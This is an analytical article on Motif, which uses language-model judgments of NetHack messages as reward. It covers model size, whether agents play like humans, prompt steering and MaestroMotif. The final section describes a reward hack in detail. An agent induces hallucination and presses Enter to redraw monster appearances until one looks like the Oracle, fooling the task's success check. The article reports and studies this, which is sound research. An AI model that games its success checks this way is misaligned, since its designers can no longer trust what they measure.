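If the language model's knowledge matters, a model that knows more should produce a better reward. Klissarov and colleagues tested this with the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. When they trained combined agents to reach the third level, the success rate rose with model size. In the oracle task, agents trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's judgments also succeeded much more consistently than the others.

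Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Motif's own code and newer models. They found no significant difference between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on either the score task or the oracle task.

Both findings can be true. The simplest explanation is that judging these messages takes a certain level of competence, beyond which more doesn't help. The small Llama 2 may have been below that level, while the small Llama 3.1, a newer model, may already be above it. The tasks also overlap only in part, since Klissarov and colleagues didn't report the effect of model size on the score and Zheng and colleagues didn't test it on the staircase tasks. With five runs per model, the experiments could easily have missed a modest advantage for the larger one.

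The earlier result may mainly show that a bad judge harms the agent's performance. If a weak language model consistently misjudges a common message, the agent can spend billions of steps exploiting the mistake. Word vectors are cruder, but they reliably favor messages that resemble the advice. This would explain how ELLM-BoW could do well even though the smaller Llama 2 models did worse than the largest. This is a guess, because no experiment has directly compared ELLM-BoW with the Llama 2 judges.

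### Performance is not style

Nearly all of these experiments measure how well agents perform, not whether they play like people. An agent could match Motif's score while playing quite differently. The table shows what the two papers report about each kind of agent.

| Agents | Performance | Style of play |
|---|---|---|
| Score-trained and Motif-only | Yes | Kills, survival, experience, depth, gold; treatment of the pet |
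| Combined | Yes | The same, except for the pet |
| RND, NovelD, E3B and a reward for every message | Yes | None |
| Motif with the zero-knowledge prompt | Yes | Only as a baseline for other prompts |
| Motif with smaller Llama 2 judges | Yes | None |
| ONI's three versions and ELLM-BoW | Yes | Experience, depth, gold and places explored |

The last row comes closest to a test of playing style. Zheng and colleagues trained agents with intrinsic reward alone and measured their progress in four ways, and ELLM-BoW was again competitive. The Motif-only agent seemed more like a player than the score-trained agent partly because it gained experience levels, and a reward built from word vectors apparently encourages this too. But the four measures don't include how long the agents survive or how they treat their pets, and two agents can reach the same experience level in very different ways.

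ONI's versions also differed from each other, though both used the same small Llama 3.1. The ranking version reached the highest experience level, while the classification version went deeper, collected more gold and explored more places. Their prompts differed, so the form of the reward may not be the only cause, but the same language model can evidently lead to either a more experienced agent or a more adventurous one. The Motif-only agent and the score-trained agent differed in a similar way, and the Motif paper attributes that difference to the language model.

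Survival could also come from the way the reward is structured. Any reward that arrives steadily throughout a game gives an agent a reason to stay alive, because the reward stops when the agent dies. This is true whether each message earns a fixed reward of 1 or a value from Llama 2. The count rule adds a reason to keep trying new things. An agent with both incentives might live longer and explore more widely than one that dives for points, even if nothing in its reward came from a language model.

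What an agent does with a longer life is more likely to depend on the language model's judgments. An agent rewarded for every message gets as much reward for bumping into things as for winning fights, so it has no particular reason to become a good fighter. Motif's default reward does provide a reason, but so does the advice in its prompt, which lists killing monsters first. Results from the zero-knowledge agent could separate Llama 2's own preferences from the effect of that advice, but Klissarov and colleagues did not include that agent in their comparison of playing styles.

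## Is this how people play NetHack?

The Motif paper uses no record of how people play, so we can't tell from it whether its agents play like people. Klissarov and colleagues compare their agents with each other and otherwise rely on their own sense of what a player would do, as when they remark that most people would not kill their pet. They may well be right, but they could have checked against the recordings of 1.5 million human games that Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) had released a year earlier with their paper *Dungeons and Data*. Roberta Raileanu is an author of both papers.

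No later work seems to have made the comparison either. The closest paper is *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, co-written by Klissarov, which rates language-model agents on a scale derived from human games. That scale measures how far an agent gets, and two players can get equally far by playing differently.

### A million and a half human games

The recordings come from nethack.alt.org, a public server known as NAO, where 48,454 people played the games between 2009 and 2020. The dataset, NLD-NAO, holds 1,511,228 games and almost ten billion screens. It doesn't record the keys players pressed, but each game comes with a log of how it ended, including the score, the number of turns, the deepest level and the cause of death.

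The missing keys are a serious problem for training an agent on these games. Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues trained a program to guess the keys, then trained an agent to imitate the players. That agent averaged about 5 points. An agent that combined this imitation with the usual reward for score reached 884 points, against 868 for one trained on the score alone, so the recordings did not produce a humanlike agent to compare with Motif's. For comparing styles of play, though, the screens should be enough, because they show the messages, the hero's experience level and the current dungeon level.

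*Dungeons and Data* also includes about 110,000 games by AutoAscend, the hand-written bot that won the 2021 competition. The two sets of games look very different:

| | People | AutoAscend |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
| Median length in game turns | 3,766 | 20,414 |
| Games in which the player killed no monster | 8.53% | 0.26% |
| Games won | 1.46% | 0% |

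The median human game is short and ends with a score well under 2,000, which NetHack classes as "Beginner". The player killed nothing in about one game in twelve, presumably because most of those games ended very early. But the mean score is about 150 times the median, because a few excellent games pull it up. About 22,000 games ended in a win, and human wins take 10,000 to 100,000 turns on average, according to figures that Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) collect in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*.

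The log records the deepest level reached in every game, but Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues don't report a typical depth. They do report that people finished Sokoban, a side branch of puzzles, in 5.93% of games and entered Gehennom, the region below the main dungeon, in 2.06%.

AutoAscend ranks just inside the top 15% of these players by mean score and the top 7% by median score. Many people tried only a few games, so the researchers also ranked it among "competent" players, meaning anyone who had ever got past the Beginner range. Among them, it ranks in the top 33% by mean score and the top 15% by median.

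These figures make the Motif claim harder to interpret. The Motif-only agent lives longer than the score-trained agent, kills more monsters and scores more. If "like people" means like the median game on a public server, those changes could move the agent toward human play or past it. In *Dungeons and Data*, the score-trained agent used a neural network similar to Motif's and already averaged about as many points as the median human game. Comparing a mean with a median is crude, but it shows that a higher score need not make an agent more typical of people.

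Comparisons of survival also need care because studies of NetHack agents often count steps (single actions), while the human logs record turns of game time. The median human game has 3,766 turns but only 1,724 recorded screens, probably because people use single commands to run down a corridor or rest for many turns. An agent that moves one square at a time could therefore take more steps than a person but survive for fewer turns.

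### A scale built from human wins

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) used the same recordings to measure progress in BALROG, a set of games for testing language models. They distrusted NetHack's own score because players can win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million, so two players with the same score could be at very different stages of the game.

They looked up how often people who had reached a given dungeon level went on to win, and did the same for experience levels. An agent that reaches dungeon level *d* and experience level *x* gets the higher of the two probabilities:

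$$\text{progress} = \max\{P(\text{win} \mid d),\; P(\text{win} \mid x)\}$$

The starting level counts as 0% and a win as 100%. Early levels are worth very little on this scale, since most people who reach them still lose. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, agents that could use ready-made skills such as exploring or fighting reached dungeon level 2.88 on average, with average progress of 1.98%.

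This is a good way to measure success in a game where hardly anyone succeeds, but it has a flaw as a measure of human-likeness that matters for Motif. Because the formula takes the higher value, an agent that dives to level 8 with a weak hero gets the same score as a person who arrives there well prepared. The people whose games produced the probability for level 8 were probably much stronger when they arrived. The formula therefore doesn't capture the difference that Klissarov and colleagues noticed between their agents. Recording a player's experience level on first reaching each dungeon level would capture it.

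*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) raises another objection to the score. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can stay near the surface and collect points without limit, and one that maximized its score perfectly would never finish the game.

The same article raises a problem for Motif too, and Pierluca D'Oro and Mikael Henaff co-wrote both the article and the Motif paper. The article describes killing as few enemies as possible as a common way for human players to keep their experience level low. The Motif paper used more kills and a higher experience level as part of its evidence that an agent played more like a person.

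### People exploit the game too

NetHack players look for loopholes all the time, though the Motif paper could easily leave readers thinking that machines do this and people play sensibly. NetHackWiki's *Cheating*, a page by players about what the community accepts, calls the matter subjective and sorts tricks from harmless to forbidden. It lists credit cloning, a way of tricking shopkeepers, among the harmless ones and suggests that the developers left it in for crafty players to find.

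Farming is more controversial. A player who farms sets up a renewable source of something valuable and collects from it for as long as they like. Gremlins, for example, multiply by dividing, but they lose health each time and eventually can't divide any more. NetHackWiki explains that players get around this with a ring of conflict, which makes the gremlins fight each other. A gremlin that kills another gains maximum health and can divide again, so the supply never runs out. Dead gremlins can leave gems, rings and sometimes a magic marker, which is normally rare. Some players think farming violates the spirit of the game, while others consider it a legitimate strategy. The developers have blocked some of the most damaging methods.

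Another trick uses the game's "bones" files, which save the level where a hero died, along with the hero's belongings, for a later character to find. In bones stuffing, a player gathers excellent equipment, gets the hero killed on purpose and collects everything with the next hero. According to NetHackWiki, this is technically within the rules, but most players think it breaks the spirit of the game. They make an exception for players who openly try to win as fast as possible with prepared bones.

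Speedrunners even exploit glitches. TASVideos, a site for people who use software to plan record-breaking games, lists glitches in NetHack 3.4.3, including ways to move the Amulet of Yendor faster than the game is supposed to allow. Developers fixed some of these glitches because they had seen speedrunners use them.

The human dataset contained exploits before Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues cleaned it. Some players start a game, look at the hero's random equipment and quit at once if they don't like it. The researchers removed these games by discarding any that a player quit or escaped from within ten turns. They also removed a game with a negative turn count, whose player had survived for more than two billion turns and overflowed the 32-bit counter. They doubted that this person was trying to win, and people would probably call the same behavior reward hacking in an agent.

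The rules discourage killing the pet, though not very strongly. According to NetHackWiki's *Alignment record*, the loss of alignment is three times the penalty for killing a peaceful creature without angering it first. But most heroes' alignment stays close to its maximum, so an established hero can probably absorb the loss. The penalty depends on the method. According to an old fan page, *Myths and Facts about Nethack*, pushing the pet into a trap also carries a 75% chance of angering the hero's god, whereas wiping out the pet's species with a scroll of genocide carries no penalty.

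Such rules suggest that most players have a reason to keep their pets, but they don't show how often people kill them, and nobody seems to have counted. There is therefore no human rate to compare with the pet-killing rates of Motif's agents and the score-trained agents, even though the treatment of pets is the paper's most vivid example of human intuition.

### Three meanings of "humanlike"

Much of the confusion comes from using "human-like" to mean three things: matching the statistics of human games, convincing observers that a person is playing, and following the spirit of the game as players understand it.

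An agent can match the statistics of human play, pass for a person or behave as players think it should without doing all three. One that dies on the second level in half its games might match the statistics of novices very well, but nobody would praise its common sense. One that farms gremlins for 50,000 turns might convince an expert that a person is playing, but annoy players who think farming is poor form. And an agent could treat its pet kindly and avoid every loophole, yet still move in a way that no person would. Klissarov and colleagues' claim that most people would not kill the pet is statistical, but much of its appeal comes from the feeling that a decent player shouldn't do it.

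Researchers have tested how convincingly agents pass for people in other games. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, used a 3D combat game in which a character had to run from a starting island to one of 16 possible goals. Paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site each watched six pairs of videos, with a person playing in one and an agent in the other. For each pair, they chose the player they thought moved more like a human would in the real world.

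Two of the three agents had an ordinary reward for reaching the goal quickly. They tended to swing the camera wildly and bump into walls, and they sometimes moved too slowly. For the third agent, the researchers added a small penalty for each of these habits and let it turn by finer angles. None of the agents used a language model. All three learned to reach the goal in about 12 seconds, so differences in skill should not have made any of them easier to identify.

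| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, map data only | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Ordinary reward, map data and images | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Added penalties and finer turns | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

The typical judge picked out the person in five of six pairs with the ordinary agents, but in three of six with the third agent, which is what guessing would give. Milani and colleagues had decided that an agent would pass if the confidence interval included 0.5, so only the third agent passed.

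The interval of 0.50 to 0.50 looks more precise than it is. Each judge's accuracy can only be a multiple of one sixth, so resampling the judges hardly moves the median. All the judges of an agent also saw the same six pairs, and a different six might have given a different result. Still, the contrast with the other two agents is large. A few hand-written penalties were apparently enough to make an agent's running look human, so passing such a test would not by itself show that an agent had picked up common sense from a language model.

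The judges also disagreed about what the question meant. One objected that a jump in the video would badly hurt a real person. Another thought that bumping into a wall looked human, because players get distracted and look away. Of the 53 explanations the researchers examined, 11 clearly referred to how people control a video game, only two clearly referred to how people move in real life, and 40 were unclear.

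Experience with games did not make the judges more accurate. Milani and colleagues suspect this was because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and they expect experience to matter more in a complete game. It would almost certainly matter in NetHack, where a newcomer watching letters move around a screen could not tell a clever retreat from a mistake.

### A test for Motif's agents

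The recordings make a proper test possible. It should start with statistics that separate styles of play from mere success, and the human games contain at least five:

| Statistic | Source in the recordings | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the game in turns | Final log | Survival |
| Experience level on first reaching each dungeon level | Status lines on screen | Diving or prepared descent |
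| Kills per 1,000 turns | Messages | Fighting, as distinct from just living longer |
| Share of turns spent on the first level | Status lines on screen | Camping near the surface |
| Whether the player killed the pet | The "rumble of distant thunder" message that usually follows | Treatment of the pet |

Averages would not be enough. When Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) examined 3,402 AutoAscend games for *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, they found two distinct patterns. In some games the bot stayed on the first level for a very long time, and in others it went down quickly, as far as level 11. Its average depth describes neither. The test should therefore compare whole distributions. A standard way to do so is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

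$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{agent}}(x) - F_{\text{people}}(x) \right|$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of games with a value of *x* or less. Half of the human games are over by turn 3,766. If, hypothetically, 90% of an agent's games were over by then, *D* for survival would be at least 0.40. *D* would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

The main comparison should probably use players who have scored more than 2,000 points at least once but have never won. Novices often die before they show any style, and winners rely on knowledge of the late game, which these agents never reach. Novices and winners should each get a separate comparison, since an agent might resemble one of those groups more. Each player should count equally, so that a few devoted people don't dominate the results. The games should use the same starting character as the agents and a 3.6 version of the rules, both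 of which the logs record.

People can put on armor and wield better weapons in NetHack, but the score task used for Motif leaves out those actions. For a fair comparison with people, Motif's agents would need the full set of actions, which Matthews and colleagues use to train their agents.

The test can tell us about language models only if it has the right control agents. Besides the score-trained agent, the test should include Motif with the zero-knowledge prompt, Motif trained on randomly shuffled verdicts, ELLM-BoW with its word vectors, and the agent rewarded for every message. AutoAscend would show how close a bot with hand-written rules can get to human play. Comparing two random halves of the human players would show how small *D* can be in practice.

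Researchers could also run Motif's reward model on the messages in the human games, which would require no new training. If Llama 2's preferences reflect how people play, competent players should earn more of Motif's reward than the score-trained agent does in the first few thousand turns.

A second part of the test could show experienced NetHack players recordings of many different games, not just six. They should judge separately whether a person was playing and whether the play was in the spirit of the game.

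If the zero-knowledge Motif agent turned out to be closer to people than the score-trained agent, that would support the claim that Motif's agents play more like people. We could credit the language model only if the zero-knowledge agent was also closer than the agents trained on shuffled verdicts and on word vectors. If those agents came equally close, the likelier explanation would be the messages and the rule that reduces the reward for repeats.

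## How far can a prompt steer the agent?

If Llama 2's judgments shape how an agent plays, changing the instructions behind those judgments should change the play. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by adding three different modifiers to the zero-knowledge prompt. Llama 2 judged the same 500,000 pairs of messages again with each modifier, so only its judgments could differ. The researchers then trained a reward model and a set of agents on each new set of judgments.

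They called the resulting agents the Gold Collector, the Descender and the Monster Slayer. They compared each with agents trained on the zero-knowledge prompt, which gives no advice about what to value. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Agent | Change from the zero-knowledge agent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
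| Monster Slayer | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

None of the intervals includes zero, so the modifiers almost certainly had an effect. Klissarov and colleagues call steering "surprisingly easy" in their plain-language account. But they report the percentages without the underlying amounts, and doubling a handful of gold pieces would be much less impressive than doubling a few hundred.

The Descender gained the least, possibly because of the rule that shrinks the reward for repeated messages. The message "You descend the stairs." is always the same, whereas messages about gold vary with the number of pieces and messages about kills vary with the monster. The Descender also had less room to improve, since Motif's other agents already go down the stairs and each new level is more dangerous than the last.

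The five runs show how much luck in training affects the results, but they don't show the effect of the prompt's exact wording. That effect can be large, since a reworded default prompt with nearly the same meaning led combined agents to solve the oracle task in a completely different way.

### What the modifiers forbid

The paper's main results table shortens the modifiers to a few words each, such as "Prefer agents that maximize their gold". The full versions, which are in the appendix, also list what Llama 2 should never prefer:

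| Agent | Prefer agents that | Never prefer agents that | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | maximize their gold | raise the score in other ways, such as fighting, or go down the dungeon | Gold |
| Descender | go down the dungeon as much as possible | maximize the score, for instance by fighting, or collect any gold | Descents |
| Monster Slayer | engage in combat, for instance by killing monsters | collect any gold or go down the dungeon | Kills |

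The paper's main text mentions that the Gold Collector and the Descender should avoid fighting, but leaves out the bans on gold and stairs. More importantly, it reports only the quantity that each modifier encouraged, so we don't know whether the Monster Slayer left gold on the floor or whether the Gold Collector stayed off the stairs.

This makes the results harder to interpret, since an agent that survived longer would tend to collect more gold and kill more monsters whatever its prompt asked for. Reporting gold, kills and dungeon level for all three agents would show whether each specialized. The Gold Collector's result gives some reason to suspect that it disobeyed its prompt, because one level holds a limited amount of gold and an agent that never takes the stairs soon runs out of places to look.

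Motif's reward is also badly suited to enforcing a ban. Suppose a monster stands between the hero and some gold. A simplified condition for the agent to attack is:

$$q\,\gamma^{k}\,V + b > U$$

*V* is the reward the agent can expect after killing the monster, and *U* is the reward it can expect if it walks away. The kill itself gives a reward of *b*. The agent survives the fight with probability *q*, and the fight takes *k* steps. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

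A prompt that encourages fighting makes *b* positive, and one that forbids it can lower *b* to zero but no further, because messages below the median earn nothing. The agent would give up gold to avoid killing only if *b* were negative. With *b* at zero and invented values of 0.98 for *q*, 0.999 for *γ* and 10 for *k*, it still attacks whenever walking away is worth less than about 97% of *V*.

The ban may not even bring *b* down to zero. The cutoff is a rank, so the top half of the reward distribution stays above it whatever the prompt forbids. If Llama 2 still rated a forbidden kill above enough other messages, the kill would still earn reward. "Never" in a Motif prompt would then mean something closer to "don't go out of your way to do this". All of this is an inference from how the reward works, and Klissarov and colleagues did not test it.

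### Which messages moved up

Klissarov and colleagues ranked the same messages with each new reward model and listed those that had risen most from the zero-knowledge ranking, to see what each modifier had changed. A message already near the top could not rise much, which probably explains why "You descend the stairs." is missing from the Descender's list. A message can also rise a long way and still fall below the median, so the lists are better evidence of a change in preference than of an actual reward.

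For the Gold Collector, the messages that rose most include "$ - 2 gold pieces." and "You hear someone counting money." The second message earns the hero nothing, but it means there is gold somewhere on the level. Messages about doors also rose, which the paper describes as another case of anticipatory reward, since there may be gold on the other side. But "It's solid stone." rose too, and bumping into a wall has no clear connection to gold.

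The Descender's list is odder. Several of its messages are about doors, which fits the goal of exploring to find stairs. But it also includes "You are lucky! Full moon tonight.", which depends on the real-world date, so no agent can cause it. Other messages are about swapping places with a kitten or a little dog. The paper suggests that Llama 2 treated this as a sign of moving quickly.

Almost everything on the Monster Slayer's list concerns fighting, but not necessarily winning. The messages "You miss the newt." and "The jackal bites!" both rose, as did "Really attack the little dog?", a confirmation the game requires before a hero can attack a peaceful creature or a pet. According to the paper, the reward model had begun to encourage attacking the pet, which was among the least preferred events under the default prompt.

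These rankings weaken the case that Motif's agents inherited any kindness toward pets from Llama 2. Swapping places with the kitten ranks near the bottom under the default prompt but rises under a prompt to descend. Attacking the dog rises under a prompt to fight. Llama 2's preferences seem to have depended on how useful each event was for the stated goal, and little on the pet's welfare.

Following an instruction doesn't prove the absence of a value. A person who normally spares the dog might still attack it if told to play as violently as possible. But the modifier is a request for combat, with killing monsters as an example and no mention of pets, and Llama 2's verdicts still extended it to the dog. Any reluctance to harm a pet was weak enough for a general request to override it.

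Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often the Monster Slayer or the other steered agents kill their pets. The game asks for confirmation before the agent attacks its pet, so the agent gets the same immediate reward for that message whether it then answers yes or no. If the default prompt protects pets mainly by withholding reward for attacking them, the Monster Slayer should kill its pet in more than 33.4% of games, the rate reported for the Motif-only agent. The released data include Llama 2's verdicts for all three modifiers, so testing this would not require running Llama 2 again.

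### Gold without killing, killing without gold

Zheng and colleagues measured both what a prompt encouraged and what it forbade. They reused Motif's modifiers to set two opposite goals: collecting gold without killing monsters, and killing monsters without collecting gold. They trained ONI's retrieval version and the word-vector baseline, ELLM-BoW, on each goal, with no reward from the game.

The two ELLM-BoW agents behaved almost identically. Both goal sentences contain the words "gold", "combat" and "killing monsters", and without word order nothing shows which of these "never" applies to. Messages about kills and messages about gold therefore resemble both goals. By contrast, one ONI agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting. Word vectors had nearly matched the language model when the advice only listed things to do, but they failed once the advice included something to avoid.

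However, the language model had more help than the word vectors in ELLM-BoW, which received only the goal sentence. For ONI, the researchers also changed the labels on the prompt's worked examples by hand to suit each goal. Under the gold goal, the prompt labels "5 gold pieces." as extremely helpful and a message about killing a goblin as contrary to the goal. Under the combat goal, those two labels are reversed. Llama 3.1 might have separated the goals without the examples, but the experiment didn't test that.

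A fairer baseline would give the word vectors the same examples. It could reward a message for resembling the helpful examples more than the unhelpful ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{N^3}\,\max\{0,\ \cos(m, h) - \cos(m, u)\}$$

Here *m*, *h* and *u* are the summed word vectors for the message, the helpful examples and the unhelpful examples, and cos is the cosine similarity. This would probably be enough to distinguish messages about gold from messages about goblins. If it produced two distinct agents, much of ONI's success would be due to the examples.

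The amounts of gold were also small. In the version published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, Zheng and colleagues' chart comparing the two ONI agents has a gold scale that goes up to only 8 pieces. The scale goes up to 15 for the ELLM-BoW agents, and to 40 in a separate chart of agents trained with the default advice. So the ONI agent told to collect gold seems to have collected less than some agents told to pursue gold, kills and stairs together. This makes sense if agents reach more gold by fighting and descending, and it suggests that the ban limited how much gold the agent collected. But the text gives no figures for how many monsters the gold agent killed, so we know that the two goals made the agents behave differently, but not how fully either agent obeyed its ban.

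### MaestroMotif gives each skill its own reward

A single reward also can't easily express a sequence of instructions, such as staying on the first level until the hero is stronger and then finding a shop. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024; International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025) splits the problem into five skills. The Discoverer explores a level and fights, the Descender looks for stairs down, the Ascender looks for stairs up, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

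For each skill, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 compared pairs of game events using a prompt written for that skill, and a separate reward model learned from those comparisons. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote Python code that determines when a skill may start, when it should stop and which one comes next. A single neural network then learned all five skills, with an extra input that indicated which one was active.

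The agent needs no further training for a new task. A person describes the goal in ordinary language, and the larger model writes a program that calls the skills in a suitable order. The model also writes a test for its program and can revise it up to three times.

The researchers averaged MaestroMotif's results over nine combinations of three skill-training runs and three sets of programs. They trained the other agents in this table separately for each task:

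| Success rate | MaestroMotif | Motif | Agent rewarded for the task and the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, a town deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also completed three multi-step tasks that Motif never completed, succeeding in 24.8%, 7.9% and 7.1% of attempts. The hardest required the hero to stay on the first level until reaching experience level 4, sell an item to a shopkeeper and then survive another 300 steps. These success rates are modest, but they show a kind of control that changing Motif's prompt did not achieve.

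More instructions alone didn't help Motif. When Klissarov and colleagues gave it all the information in MaestroMotif's prompts, including the generated code, its success rates stayed at 9% for the Mines and about 2% for the Oracle's level. Splitting the skills seems to have mattered more. The skills also had to be learned together in the same games. When each game trained only one skill, most failed to improve, presumably because the agent can't practice selling as a Merchant until another skill has brought it to a shop.

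In early experiments, messages alone contained too little information to produce suitable rewards for the separate skills. "You kill the newt!" reads the same on every level, so a reward model can't use it to judge whether the hero is making progress downward. The researchers therefore added the hero's dungeon level and experience level, along with how the game state had changed over the previous 100 steps. Without the hero's statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of its full value. Leaving out the changes over time reduced performance by a similar amount. A hero described as hungry may have been full a while ago or may just have recovered from fainting, and those situations call for different play.

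This may be another reason why Motif's Descender, whose reward model could not see how deep the hero was, improved so little.

MaestroMotif's prompts also include bans. The Discoverer must not change levels, the Merchant must not steal, and every skill must avoid angering the hero's god. The rewards still can't punish violations, because the cutoff keeps only the top 5% for the Discoverer and the top 15% for the other skills, and sets everything else to zero. The code gives firmer control, since a program can keep the Descender from starting until the hero reaches experience level 4, but it can't guarantee that the Discoverer won't go down the stairs on its own. The main results count completed tasks and sales, not thefts, so here too it's unclear how well the agent obeys the prompts.

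### Steering a model that plays

Steering Motif is slow because each new modifier requires judging all the pairs again and training a new agent from scratch. When a language model chooses the moves itself, a new instruction can take effect in the next game.

*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes a system that reads a personality from a text file before it tests a game. Two runs with different personas both finished the game but took different routes and completed different quests. Two runs are too few to show that the personas caused these differences, since the same persona might take another route on a second attempt. The article explicitly makes no claim to reproduce human behavior.

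Speed is the drawback of this approach. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), a study of computer-controlled game characters, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters took 43.7 milliseconds per decision. A game that updates its picture 30 to 60 times a second has only 16 to 33 milliseconds for each update. The study's preferred alternative is a single fast policy, learned by reinforcement learning, that many characters share and that takes a persona as part of its input.

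Researchers can also steer a language model without changing its prompt. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) altered a model's internal activity along directions associated with traits such as altruism and forgiveness while it played standard games from game theory. This changed both the model's choices and the reasons it gave for them, but not always together. A model steered toward altruism might therefore sound more generous without playing more generously, so researchers testing steering need to examine the model's moves as well as its explanations.

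## Why did one agent hallucinate its goal instead of reaching it?

The strangest behavior in the Motif experiments, which no prompt asked for, appeared in the oracle task, where the agent has to find a character called the Oracle. Combined agents succeeded fairly often, whereas earlier agents had made no real progress unless they learned from human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched the successful games, they saw that the agents almost never went past the first level of the dungeon, even though the Oracle lives on level five or deeper.

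### How the agent earned its reward

Küttler and colleagues designed the task to test exploration, since finding the Oracle means going down several staircases and often searching each level thoroughly. But the software only checks whether the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent, as D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. If it is, the software marks the task as solved and rewards the agent.

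The map shows what the hero sees, and a NetHack hero can hallucinate. To a hallucinating hero, every monster looks like some other creature or character, chosen at random. The combined agent learned to use this in four steps:

1. It runs in circles for thousands of steps, staying alive until a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate.
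3. It lets another monster come close and doesn't attack, although it would normally fight.
4. It waits until the monster happens to look like the Oracle, and the software registers a success.

D'Oro calls this wireheading, a term for tampering with the sensor that a reward depends on. It is also reward hacking, which means collecting a reward in a way its designer did not intend.

Neither reward led to this behavior when an agent trained on it alone. According to D'Oro, agents trained only on the task's reward learned nothing, agents trained only on Motif's reward played in their usual way, and neither group ever found the Oracle. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded in 30% of games.

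By the third step, Motif's preferences had little effect. Motif's reward favors landing blows and killing monsters, yet the agent holds back from both. One success adds 500 to the total reward, which outweighs 4,000 new messages with a value of 1.2. Even if Llama 2's preferences are sensible, they can hardly influence the agent once it knows how to get a reward that large.

Accounts of the success rate differ. The 2023 preprint of the Motif paper, by Klissarov and colleagues, gives about 30%, as does D'Oro. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behavior that Aaron Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, gives 40% and cites the paper's 2024 conference version, whose abstract contains no success rate. The 30% figure seems safer because it appears in two accounts by the people who ran the experiment. Anyone can check it against the average returns for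 several training runs, which are included in their released code. Each success gives a reward of 50 before weighting, so an average return of 15 would mean a success rate of about 30%.

### A player doubts the odds

A NetHack player who read D'Oro's post on the forum LessWrong thought the trick was too unlikely to work. The game has about 385 types of monster, so a hallucinated monster should rarely look like the Oracle. If it takes on a new random appearance every turn, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in *n* turns is:

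$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{385}\right)^{n}$$

The player worked out that reaching a 30% chance would take about 137 turns next to a monster. A beginning hero would probably not survive that long without fighting back. Staying next to a pet would be safer, but a pet is faster than the hero and tends to move away. The hallucination lasts about 200 turns, and by the same formula, spending all of them next to a monster would give only a 41% chance.

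The player wondered whether the software checked only for the "@" sign, which the Oracle shares with about 80 other monsters. If so, the agent could simply have stood next to a shopkeeper on the second or third level.

Klissarov examined the code and the agent's behavior and replied that the check is specific to the Oracle. But the agent had found a way around the odds by pressing Enter, which changes what the hero hallucinates without letting any game time pass, so the monster next to the hero never gets a turn to attack. The agent keeps pressing Enter until the Oracle appears.

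This corrects the paper, which describes the agent as having to hope it survives the encounter. It also means *n* can be far larger than 200, and after 1,000 presses the formula gives a chance of about 93%. The hard part is probably finding a yellow mold and staying alive until then, which may be why the agents failed in most games.

The trick worked because the software accepted hallucinated symbols in its success check and let the agent redraw them as often as it liked at no risk.

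Another reader asked whether the idea had come from the language model. A third reader, who had talked with one of the researchers, said it had not. This fits how Motif works, since Llama 2 never plays the game and its prompt didn't mention the Oracle. The agent found the trick through trial and error.

### A few different words

The agent hallucinated its goal when Llama 2 received the default prompt. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a reworded prompt with almost the same meaning. In the default version, Llama 2 has to analyze two "descriptions" and choose the one more likely to "make some progress towards the goal". In the reworded version, it has to explain the meaning and obvious effect of two "messages", choose the one more likely to "show improvement", and comment on its uncertainty. Both prompts contain the same advice about what to value.

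Combined agents trained with the reworded prompt went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. But on the score task, Klissarov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two prompts for either combined or Motif-only agents.

They explain the contrast by how many kinds of play each task rewards. An agent can raise its score in many ways, so a small change in its preferences makes little difference to the total. The oracle task rewards one event, which the agent can seemingly bring about in two very different ways. An agent that happens to succeed a few times in one way gets a huge reward and has little reason to try the other. A slight change in Motif's reward could therefore determine which way the agent learns.

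If this is right, the reworded prompt changed where the agent spent its time early in training rather than making it more honest, and a third wording could have led to either result. D'Oro similarly concludes that engineers may find it hard to predict whether a system like Motif will behave as intended.

The evidence that the wording mattered is weak, however, because the researchers tried only one rewording. Reward models trained on the same verdicts also vary from one run to the next. Training several on each prompt's verdicts would show whether the wording or chance caused the difference. The team has released both sets of verdicts, so others could also check whether the reworded prompt led Llama 2 to favor stairs more or corpses less.

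### Finding the Oracle sober

Klissarov and colleagues then closed the loophole with a version of the task they named oracle-sober, in which the agent succeeds only if it stands by the Oracle while the hero is not hallucinating. The combined agent still solved this version, though less often than the original.

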